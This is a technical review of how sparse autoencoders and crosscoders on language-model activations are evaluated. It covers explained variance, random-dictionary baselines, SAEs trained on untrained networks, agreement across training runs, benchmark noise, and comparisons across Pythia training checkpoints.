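Both columns rank the SAEs in the same order. Explained variance can therefore help researchers choose between SAEs for the same activations, even if an SAE that explains 80% of the variance has learned few of the features.

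A decoder can also reconstruct its input almost perfectly without recovering the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 fits to data with 256 known features. The error was close to its minimum, but no fit recovered all the features, and the average share recovered was below 4% in each of the ten settings tested. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, so the SAEs used far more latents on each input than there were features present.

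### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues instead stopped part of the SAE from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens, and compared them with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction and only the encoder learns.
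- With a soft-frozen decoder, a direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, which largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. The classification score is the accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept in text, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others, such as its language.

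| Version | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic directions | 43.0% | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Fully trained SAEs explained more variance than the baselines, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match them on all the standard measures. The soft-frozen decoder leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the fully trained SAE, so its error is 45% larger. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen version.

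The claim has more support from the other tests, where 19 of 60 comparisons showed no significant difference. But each comparison used only three training runs, which could easily miss a real difference. Also, no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on classification and the soft-frozen decoder on editing.

The baselines also did well on interpretability, again scored by how well a language model could predict where a latent activates. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. However, the encoder determines when a latent activates, and the soft-frozen version's encoder was free to learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

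#### What a random dictionary should score

We can estimate how much a random dictionary would explain if the activations had no structure at all. Take an activation $x$ of length one that points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. Its dot product with a random latent direction is $z_i/\sqrt{d}$, where $z_i$ behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest $z_i$ and add up their directions, each weighted by $z_i$. The components along $x$ add up to $\sum z_i^2/\sqrt{d}$. The other components point in random directions, so their sum has a squared length of only about $\sum z_i^2$. With the best overall scale, the explained share is therefore about

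$$\frac{A}{1+A}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} z_i^2.$$

For Gemma-2-2B, the 160 largest of 73,728 draws have an average $z_i^2$ of about 10, which gives $A \approx 0.69$ and a predicted explained share of 41%. For the Llama-3-8B SAEs, with 131,072 latents and 4,096 dimensions, the predicted share is 30%. The measured shares for BatchTopK SAEs with frozen isotropic directions were 43% and 27%, respectively. Real activations are not isotropic and the encoders were trained, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that an SAE of this size can explain 30% to 40% of the variance without its directions matching anything in the network. The fully trained SAEs explained much more, 85% and 81%.

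#### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most surprising baseline because it comes closest to full training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent's allowed range contains a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that the decoder can't have learned meaningful directions.

A latent can still be useful without fully reaching a feature. If it starts at the random direction $r$, it can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$ for any feature direction $f$ perpendicular to $r$. Its cosine similarity with $f$ is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. If four latents move towards the same feature from different starting points, their random parts partly cancel, and together they can explain about 69% of the feature's squared length. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot about the network, so it is a poor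 example of a decoder that can't discover the network's features.

Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the maximum possible similarity with $f$ from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 78.5% to 69.1%, but the classification score only fell from 0.659 to 0.637. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached 80% explained variance after 5% of its training, when most directions were still close to their starting points, and finished at 86%. An SAE can therefore achieve much of its score without moving its directions far, which is a good reason to run the frozen-decoder baseline for any new training method.

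### Clusters instead of sums

Heimersheim's clustering experiment on Pythia-70M provides a different kind of baseline. With 4,096 cluster centres, it explained 72% to 86% of the variance. Clustering is equivalent to a dictionary in which exactly one latent is active for each activation, at a fixed strength. It reaches these scores even though it can't represent an activation as a sum of features, so a similar score from an SAE is not evidence for superposition.

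However, the clusters do this well only because the variance is very uneven. Choosing one of 4,096 clusters conveys 12 bits, and in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, 12 bits can explain at most $1 - 2^{-24/512} \approx 3\%$ of isotropic noise. Delisle and Tan found that 82% of the variance at this model's middle layer lay along one direction, which a few clusters could cover. Scoring the clusters on the remaining variance would be a much better test. Heimersheim did not consider the result strong evidence against SAEs, partly because clustering is a powerful way to fit data.

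### SAEs on untrained networks

Random weights in the network are a more direct test of whether an SAE has found something that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

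- the model at step 0, with its original random weights from before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the network) and the output matrix;
- a control with trained weights but a new random vector for each token, so that the same word enters as a different vector every time.

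Explained variance, cosine similarity and interpretability scores were broadly similar for the trained and randomized models, and often far lower for the control. Models with re-randomized weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did, possibly because re-randomizing kept the overall size of the trained weights.

The gap in interpretability scores between random and trained networks was, however, wider in Pythia-70M than in larger models. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts so badly that there is no predictive performance for a reconstruction to preserve. In the random networks, a latent's strongest activations tended to fall on one token or a few, while in the trained models they spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues allow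 that SAEs may learn more from trained networks, and claim only that the usual average scores fail to show it.

SAEs with similar explained variance can also differ in how much of the content they reconstruct. In Pythia-160M, training produces a single direction that accounts for 93% of the variance after the fourth layer, while in random copies the largest share is about 5%. Suppose that SAEs on both networks explain 98% of the variance and reconstruct this direction perfectly. The SAE on the trained network then misses 29% of the remaining variance, while the SAE on the random network misses about 2%. If the scores include the tokens with massive activations, equal scores would mean that the random network was much easier to reconstruct.

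#### Structure that comes from the text

One reply to these results is that an SAE on a random network does have something to discover. Text has sparse structure of its own, because any given word or topic appears in only a few places. A random layer passes this structure on. If its input is a sum of features, $x = \sum_j a_j v_j$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W v_j).$$

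The directions have changed, but the strengths $a_j$ and their sparsity have not. A real layer also contains nonlinearities, so Heap and colleagues tested small random MLPs. The outputs still had a sparse structure that SAEs could use. The random MLPs also made some inputs, including Gaussian noise, easier to describe sparsely, so part of the structure may come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity or adding to it matters more in transformers.

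The control removed the consistent link between a word and its vector, and its reconstruction scores were much worse. This supports the explanation that the structure comes from the text. That explanation is a good defence against the claim that SAEs invent structure, but it also means that a high score on a trained network may reflect structure that was already in the text and that the network did not have to learn.

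Other tests separate trained and random networks better. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the random and final versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the final version scored significantly higher on most of the suite's tests. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed most of these tests to compare SAEs on the same network.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, define a latent's meaning by which prompts activate it and how it changes the network's output. They argue that latents from the untrained Pythia-70M still have causes and effects, but no pattern that a person could recognize connects them. This is an argument about what counts as meaning, and a reconstruction score cannot test it. In the trained Pythia-70M, they found latents for plural nouns, and removing these latents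 made the network produce singular verbs.

A latent can affect the output when researchers switch it on, even if the network does not normally use it that way. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent that consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of prompts such as "The dogs that the cat sees". Without this intervention, the latent's activation depended on the grammatical number of "cat" instead of "dogs", so the network was not using it to match the verb to its subject. They therefore also check how strongly a latent activates when they don't intervene.

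### Do different training runs find the same latents?

If an SAE recovers the network's own features, a second SAE trained from a different random starting point should recover them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. When the SAEs had about 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK SAEs usually reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs, but a smaller share of their latents matched between runs, even at equal sparsity.

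SAEs from different training runs can explain nearly the same share of variance but learn different directions. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on two layers of Pythia-70M in eight runs. The fraction of variance unexplained was between 10.90% and 10.94% at one layer and between 15.5% and 15.6% at the next. Li then tried to write each latent's direction in one run as a combination of a few directions from another run. Only 20% of the directions matched a single counterpart.

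Two SAEs can both reconstruct activations perfectly with almost unrelated latents. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations along a single direction $v$, using the cancelling pairs of latents described earlier. Suppose one dictionary has the pair $0.1v \pm 0.995u$ and another has $0.1v \pm 0.995u'$, where $v$, $u$ and $u'$ are perpendicular. Every latent in one pair then has a cosine similarity of 0.01 with every latent in the other.

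#### Reconstruction settles first

A low error early in training is especially weak evidence. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for an arithmetic task. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the data, when dictionaries from different runs were still no more alike than random ones. With TopK, their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise reports similarity within 1.5% of the random level after reconstruction appeared to have converged.

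The random level is needed because a large dictionary usually contains something similar to any given direction. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.08, and the similarity is higher in smaller networks. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to features. When Liu reset inactive latents during training, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.888, then fell below that of runs without resets.

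*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but 17% of its latents had a close match in the reference. A close match required a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The share was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

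Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction by loss recovered with zero ablation, a lenient score that would level off early in any case. The agreement between their dictionaries may also be inflated. In two of their three example pairs, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. The latents may therefore partly resemble each other because training never moved them far from those weights.

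#### What disagreement means

Low agreement does not prove that the latents are wrong. If a network has many more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could each find a different subset of real features. Two runs could also describe the same part of the activation with different directions, as in the example with $u$ and $u'$. To support this second explanation, Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that changed between runs contributed little to reconstruction and fell into small subspaces that did reappear.

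Li's results also suggest that matching latents one to one understates what runs have in common. Li computed how latents at one layer affect those at the next, and tried to predict these effects in one run from those in another. One-to-one matching reproduced 22% of the effects' squared size, and combinations of a few latents reproduced 57%.

High agreement between runs would not show that the latents are the network's own features either. If L0 is too low, for example, mixing correlated features in a latent lowers the training loss, and every run could learn the same mixtures. Agreement is best seen as a minimum requirement for treating a single latent as a finding about the network, while a claim about the subspace that a group of latents covers needs less evidence.

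### Does better reconstruction go with better results on other tests?

SAEBench was built to answer this question, and the evidence so far is that better reconstruction often makes little visible difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs designed mainly for better reconstruction, including TopK, BatchTopK, gated and JumpReLU SAEs, often had indistinguishable scores on the suite's tests. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures in the usual range of L0, despite slightly worse reconstruction at a given sparsity.

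Two of those wins, on spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), are doubtful. SCR tests whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and TPP tests whether removing latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. David Chanin's audit of the suite, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

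Chanin also used synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. An ideal decoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Classifying text with a few latents was a better guide because its scores generally rose with the similarity between latents and true features. But those scores soon approached the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

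The scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be to count as reliably different.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Classification with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Classification with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
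| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues tested their random baselines with the five-dataset version of classification, on the same layer of the same model. Their best frozen decoder scored 0.029 below the fully trained SAE, a gap too small to detect reliably from single scores. They averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise, but some of the apparent ties are probably still due to noise in the test. The version with 113 datasets could show whether the trained SAE is better.

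Measures of reconstruction are much less noisy than most other measures. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Tests ranked very different SAEs in a broadly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for the four similar variants.

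Reconstruction error can be measured precisely, but it is not a valid test of whether the latents are right. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic test, when L0 was too low, the SAE with mixed features had a clearly lower error than the one built from the true features. Researchers can usually establish that a small improvement in explained variance is real, but most available tests are too noisy to show whether the latents have also improved.

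## How can explained variance be compared across training checkpoints?

Explained variance can detect small differences between decoders trained on the same activations, but it is harder to compare across a network's training because the activations change too. Most such comparisons use Pythia, whose developers released 154 checkpoints of each model: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. If one decoder explains 80% of the variance at step 1,000 and another explains 90% at step 143,000, the network may have become easier to describe with a few directions. The increase could also occur because the second decoder had more training, more active latents or an easier target.

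### When the denominator changes

Explained variance can rise between checkpoints because the activations have become easier to reconstruct, even if the decoder has not improved. Suppose that the activations at an early checkpoint have a variance of 100 and the decoder's mean squared error is 20, so the decoder explains 80% of the variance. By a later checkpoint, the network has developed one strong new direction that adds another 100 to the variance, and the decoder reconstructs this direction perfectly. The variance is now 200 and the error is still 20, so explained variance has risen to 90%, although the decoder reconstructs everything outside the new direction no better than before.

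Comparing raw errors instead can make a decoder look worse when only the scale of the activations has changed. If every activation becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, the variance and the error both double, but the FVU stays at 20%. It is therefore best to report the error, the variance and their ratio.

The spread of the activations can also shrink, which raises the FVU if the error stays the same. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that the representations of Pythia-410M compress significantly late in training. The paper measures spread by entropy, so the variance in the FVU's denominator may not change by the same amount.

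Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that the cosine similarity between unrelated activations came close to 1 early in the training of a GPT-2 small replication. None of the other models they tested collapsed this severely. If activations of length one have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, their mean has a squared length of about 0.99 and their variance is only about 0.01. A score that doesn't subtract the mean would then give 99% to a decoder that outputs only its bias.

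### Four designs

Researchers can compare checkpoints in four ways, which differ in how much of the decoder may change along with the network.

| Design | What stays the same | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A new SAE for each checkpoint | The training recipe | Differences in L0 and convergence |
| An SAE started from the previous checkpoint's | The recipe and, roughly, each latent's identity | Later SAEs have had more training |
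| One frozen SAE | The encoder and decoder | Rotated features look like missing ones |
| One crosscoder for many checkpoints | Each latent's strength on a token | The encoder reads all checkpoints at once |

### A new SAE for each checkpoint

The most direct design is to train a new SAE for each checkpoint. Each SAE can adapt fully to its checkpoint, so the score estimates how well a sparse decoder of a given size can reconstruct that checkpoint's activations. Random initialization adds little noise, since the FVU barely varied between Li's runs on Pythia-70M.

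The design is much worse for following individual latents, because SAEs from different runs learn partly different dictionaries even when trained on the same activations. A latent that appears at one checkpoint and not at the next may reflect a change in the network or a different random initialization of the SAE.

Even with the same training settings at every checkpoint, a change in the scale of the activations can change the total explained variance. If the activations become twice as long, the squared error grows fourfold but an L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ is effectively half as strong. The SAE then activates more latents and explains more variance, even if the structure of the activations hasn't changed. Rescaling the activations to the same average length at every checkpoint avoids this problem.

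### Starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE

Xu and colleagues propose SAE-Track, which trains an SAE on the first checkpoint and then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one's weights. This takes less compute than training each SAE from scratch, and a latent at one checkpoint is usually related to the latent with the same index at the next.

The method relies on activations changing gradually. Let $\theta$ be the weights that produce an activation $x$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Suppose that the gradient is never longer than $G$, and that changing the weights by a distance $r$ never moves the activation by more than $Lr$. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

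$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta^{(t)} - \theta^{(t-1)} \rVert \le \eta L G.$$

With a small enough learning rate, the old SAE should therefore nearly fit the new activations.

However, this bound covers a single training step. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 1,000 times as large and may guarantee very little. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training can depart from these assumptions and that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most latents' directions turn sharply around step 1,000, so continuity is probably weakest there.

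Xu and colleagues trained SAEs for every Pythia-410M checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that. They trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The whole series used about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE had used 300 million.

To check the result, they trained an ordinary SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint and compared its loss, squared error, explained variance and L0 with those of the tracked SAE. The two performed similarly, and the tracked SAE converged much faster. This is good evidence that the shortcut works at the end of training, when the network changes slowly. The evidence is weaker for the early checkpoints, because the network changes quickly there and some SAEs had only 5 million tokens of training to adapt.

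The design also confounds the network's training with the SAE's. At the last checkpoint, the SAE has trained on more than three times as many tokens as it had at the first. If 300 million tokens weren't enough for it to converge, explained variance could rise along the series even if the network never changed. One could measure this effect by running the same schedule with a single checkpoint at every stage.

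Xu and colleagues ran the series backwards, starting from the final checkpoint, to test whether early features take up capacity that later ones need. Latents formed and aligned in much the same way as in the forward series. They compared the latents' meanings and directions. Also comparing explained variance would show how much the score at each checkpoint depends on the order of training.

### One frozen SAE for every checkpoint

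Reconstructing every checkpoint's activations with the same frozen SAE removes any difference in the decoder's training. But the score then measures only how much of each checkpoint's variance fits the directions learned at one of them.

A low score for a frozen SAE at an early checkpoint can mean that the features were absent or that they pointed in other directions. If a feature's direction at that checkpoint is at an angle $\alpha$ to the frozen latent's direction, the latent can explain at most $\cos^2 \alpha$ of the feature's squared length. This is 75% at 30°, 25% at 60° and nothing at 90°. Rotating all the activations would greatly lower the frozen SAE's score, but a new SAE trained on the rotated activations would score as well as before. A shift in the mean activation also adds a constant error that the frozen decoder's bias cannot correct.

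He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested a frozen dictionary on Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix rather than its activations. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token and converts the network's last activation into a score for each token. An SAE trained on the final checkpoint's rows reconstructed them well but failed on the rows of early checkpoints. The researchers had centred and rescaled the rows at each checkpoint, so a shift in the mean or a change in overall size cannot explain the failure.

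SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint explained 73% to 82% of the variance in the rows, so even the early matrices could be largely reconstructed. However, these SAEs used far more latents than the ones in earlier sections, with 11% to 14% of their 8,192 latents active on an average row. A dictionary fitted to the end of training can therefore miss structure that another dictionary of the same kind would capture. A frozen SAE would probably also fail on early activations because their directions change so much, but the weights of one matrix are only indirect evidence for this.

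Frozen SAEs do better when the networks are similar. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, took SAEs trained on the middle-layer residual stream of base models and tested them on the chat models fine-tuned from those base models. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, splicing the base model's SAE into the chat model gave a similar cross-entropy loss to splicing in the chat model's own SAE. The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. It also failed on activations with unusually large norms, such as those of the beginning-of-text token. These were less than 1% of activations, but the SAE's errors on them affected other tokens, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of much of the analysis.

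Chat training normally uses much less compute than the original training, so these results are better evidence about neighbouring checkpoints than about distant ones. A frozen SAE is a reasonable way to measure how far a network has moved from a reference checkpoint, but it is the worst of the four designs for measuring how much any sparse decoder could explain.

Aligning the checkpoints first might improve the comparison. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. One could fit a rotation from an early checkpoint's activations to the final ones before applying the frozen SAE. If the score recovered, the features had mostly rotated together. A rotation is safer than a general affine map because it cannot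 stretch some directions and shrink others, which would change their shares of the variance.

### One crosscoder for many checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for all the checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, while Ge and colleagues used 32. For a given token in a given text, let $x^{(t)}$ be the activation at checkpoint $t$. The encoder adds up contributions from all the checkpoints to get one strength for each latent:

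$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\,x^{(t)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which combines these shared strengths with its own directions:

$$\hat{x}^{(t)} = b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(t)}.$$

In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x^{(t)} - \hat{x}^{(t)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i^{(t)} \rVert.$$

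As in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, called the decoder norm.

#### What a decoder norm indicates

The decoder norm $\lVert d_i^{(t)} \rVert$ is the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint $t$ per unit of strength. If a latent has strength 5 on some token and norms of 0, 0.2 and 1 at three checkpoints, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 5. A direction that doesn't improve the reconstruction at a checkpoint still increases the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. A norm that starts near zero and later rises therefore suggests that the network acquired the feature between those checkpoints.

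Only the shape of a latent's decoder-norm curve across checkpoints is meaningful, because halving the latent's strengths and doubling all its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstructions nor the loss. Researchers usually divide each latent's norms by their maximum. Unless they also rescale each checkpoint's activations first, the norms grow when the activations get larger, even if the feature's share of the activation stays the same.

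Ge and colleagues checked whether a latent's decoder norm at a checkpoint reflects what that checkpoint's activations contain. For each latent in a small crosscoder on Pythia-160M, they trained a linear classifier at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activation whether the latent was active. The classifier's error correlated with the decoder norm at −0.87 on average. When the norm was high, that checkpoint's activations usually contained the information that the latent represents.

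#### What the shared code does to the score

The encoder takes activations from every checkpoint as input, including later ones. Suppose a feature is weak and hard to detect at step 500 but obvious at step 143,000. The encoder can detect it in the final activation, and the decoder for step 500 can then add the small amount of that feature present at step 500. The score at step 500 would include variance that no SAE could have explained from that checkpoint's activations alone.

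There is also an effect in the other direction, because all the checkpoints share one dictionary. The two effects may roughly cancel, since Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoders had similar explained variance and L0 to separate SAEs at each checkpoint. This comparison is worth repeating for any new crosscoder before treating its explained variance as a property of the network.

The loss also gives more weight to checkpoints with longer activations. If late activations are twice as long as early ones, the same relative error counts four times as much, so training favours the late checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues avoid this by rescaling.

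The choice of checkpoints matters too, at least for the latents. In He, Shen and colleagues' crosscoder for the unembedding matrix of Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were strong early and then faded. When they fitted another crosscoder only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share fell to 0.02%. The network was the same, but latents specific to the earliest checkpoints would not have helped the second crosscoder reconstruct the later ones.

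### Latents that only look specific to one model

The sparsity penalty can also make decoder norms misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways in which a crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version can make a shared latent look specific to the chat model. Both problems apply equally to two checkpoints from the same training run.

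The first is complete shrinkage. As in an SAE, an L1 penalty reduces each contribution by up to $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature that should contribute 5 in the chat model and 1 in the base model contributes 4 and 0. Its base direction disappears, and the part it should have explained is added to the base model's reconstruction error. Across training checkpoints, this can make gradual growth look sudden. A feature whose true contributions at four checkpoints are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 would appear as 0, 0, 1 and 3, so it would seem to emerge only at the third.

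The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different latents for the same feature in the two models. If a feature makes a contribution of magnitude 3 in each model, one latent with a direction for both has a penalty of $3\lambda + 3\lambda$. Two latents that are active on the same tokens, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, have the same total penalty and reconstruction error, so the L1 loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Decoupling doesn't affect explained variance, but it makes a feature that persists across both models look like one that disappeared and another that emerged.

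Minder and colleagues test for both with a method called latent scaling. For a latent that seems specific to the chat model, they find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{x} \lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h^{\text{base}}$ is the base activation. They then divide by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that it is equally present in both. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the fit on the base model's reconstruction error, where shrinkage would leave the feature, and on its reconstruction, where decoupling would.

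One comparison used two crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. The crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model based on their decoder norms, but most of them failed a test of whether they really were. Most such latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder norms, and it discourages splitting a shared concept into a separate latent for each model, because the two latents would take up two of the limited number that can be active.

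Minder and colleagues used each crosscoder's latents to turn base activations into approximate chat activations. Both crosscoders reduced the KL divergence from the chat model by 59%, so the better crosscoder did not explain more of the difference between the models. Using the chat model's reconstruction error instead of the latents worked slightly better over full responses. The differences between two versions of a network can therefore be in the unexplained part as much as in the latents, and comparing only decoder norms would miss that part.

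The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues use an L1 penalty, so both problems could affect them. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which should greatly reduce the shrinkage of strong latents. But nearly the full penalty still applies to weak latents, including those for features that have only just begun to form. Latent scaling would be useful for checking whether any latent really starts when it appears to.

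### What else to hold fixed or report

Identical settings can give different L0 values at different checkpoints, even after rescaling. He, Shen and colleagues trained separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints, and the average number of active latents ranged from 925 to 1,150. TopK removes this difference by fixing L0. With other methods, researchers can train several SAEs at each checkpoint and compare checkpoints at equal L0. A crosscoder with an ordinary ReLU has the same L0 at every checkpoint because the checkpoints share latent strengths, but this count includes latents whose decoder vectors have shrunk almost to zero. Ge and colleagues instead count a latent as active at a checkpoint only if its strength multiplied by its decoder norm at that checkpoint exceeds a threshold.

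The same number of SAE training tokens may be enough for one checkpoint and too few for another. Doubling that number at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint would show whether the differences in explained variance between checkpoints depend on the training budget.

Each checkpoint should process the same passages, cut to the same length, and be scored on the same tokens. Some studies exclude tokens whose activation vectors have unusually large norms. Applying this rule separately to each checkpoint might remove no tokens for an untrained network and 1% for a trained one, so it is safer to choose the tokens once and exclude them at every checkpoint.

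In real networks, the growth of massive activations changes the FVU's denominator, as in the first example. In Pythia-160M, training raises the first principal component's share of the variance at one layer from about 5% to 93%. A decoder that reconstructs this component perfectly and misses 20% of the remaining variance would have an FVU of 19% before training and 1.4% after it. Researchers can detect this effect by recomputing the component at each checkpoint and reporting its share of the variance together with the content FVU.

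## Does the unexplained part grow or shrink as the network trains?

The answer depends on the measure. In the small open models studied so far, replacing activations with their reconstructions generally harms the network's predictions more at later checkpoints. The unexplained share of variance shows a less consistent trend. It seems to have been larger at some earlier checkpoints than at the end of training and smaller at others, although the decoders did not use the same number of latents at every checkpoint.

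Solinsky and Pakhomov found that SAEs explained about the same share of variance in Pythia-70M before and after training, and took this to suggest that training does not make activations more statistically regular. But comparing only the start and end of training would miss any rise and fall in the score in between, and the variance may consist of different things at the end than at the start.

### Explained variance at 32 checkpoints

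Ge and colleagues provide the most detailed record. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. They also trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings, then plotted explained variance and L0 at every checkpoint for both the crosscoders and the SAEs.

The two kinds of decoder had similar scores, with explained variance ranging from roughly 80% to 97% across the checkpoints and L0 from roughly 20 to 120. On the final checkpoint, decoders with an L0 of about 60 to 180 explained about 87% to 91% of the variance. So some earlier checkpoints were easier to reconstruct than the final one and others were harder, at least with these settings.

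The changes in L0 make this hard to interpret. In Choi and colleagues' comparison on the final Pythia-160M, using four times as many active latents halved the unexplained share. If the same relation held throughout training, a sixfold change in L0 would change the unexplained share by a factor of about 2.4. The share varied by a factor of more than six, from about 3% to 20%, so L0 alone probably doesn't account for the whole range. A firm answer would need scores at equal L0, which Ge and colleagues compared only on the final checkpoint.

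### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of latents. Some exist from the random initialization, drop and recover suddenly around step 128, and then gradually fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000 and reach full strength at various later points. Around step 1,000, most latents' directions also turn until they are nearly perpendicular to their old ones. After that they turn slowly, and most of the newly formed latents persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

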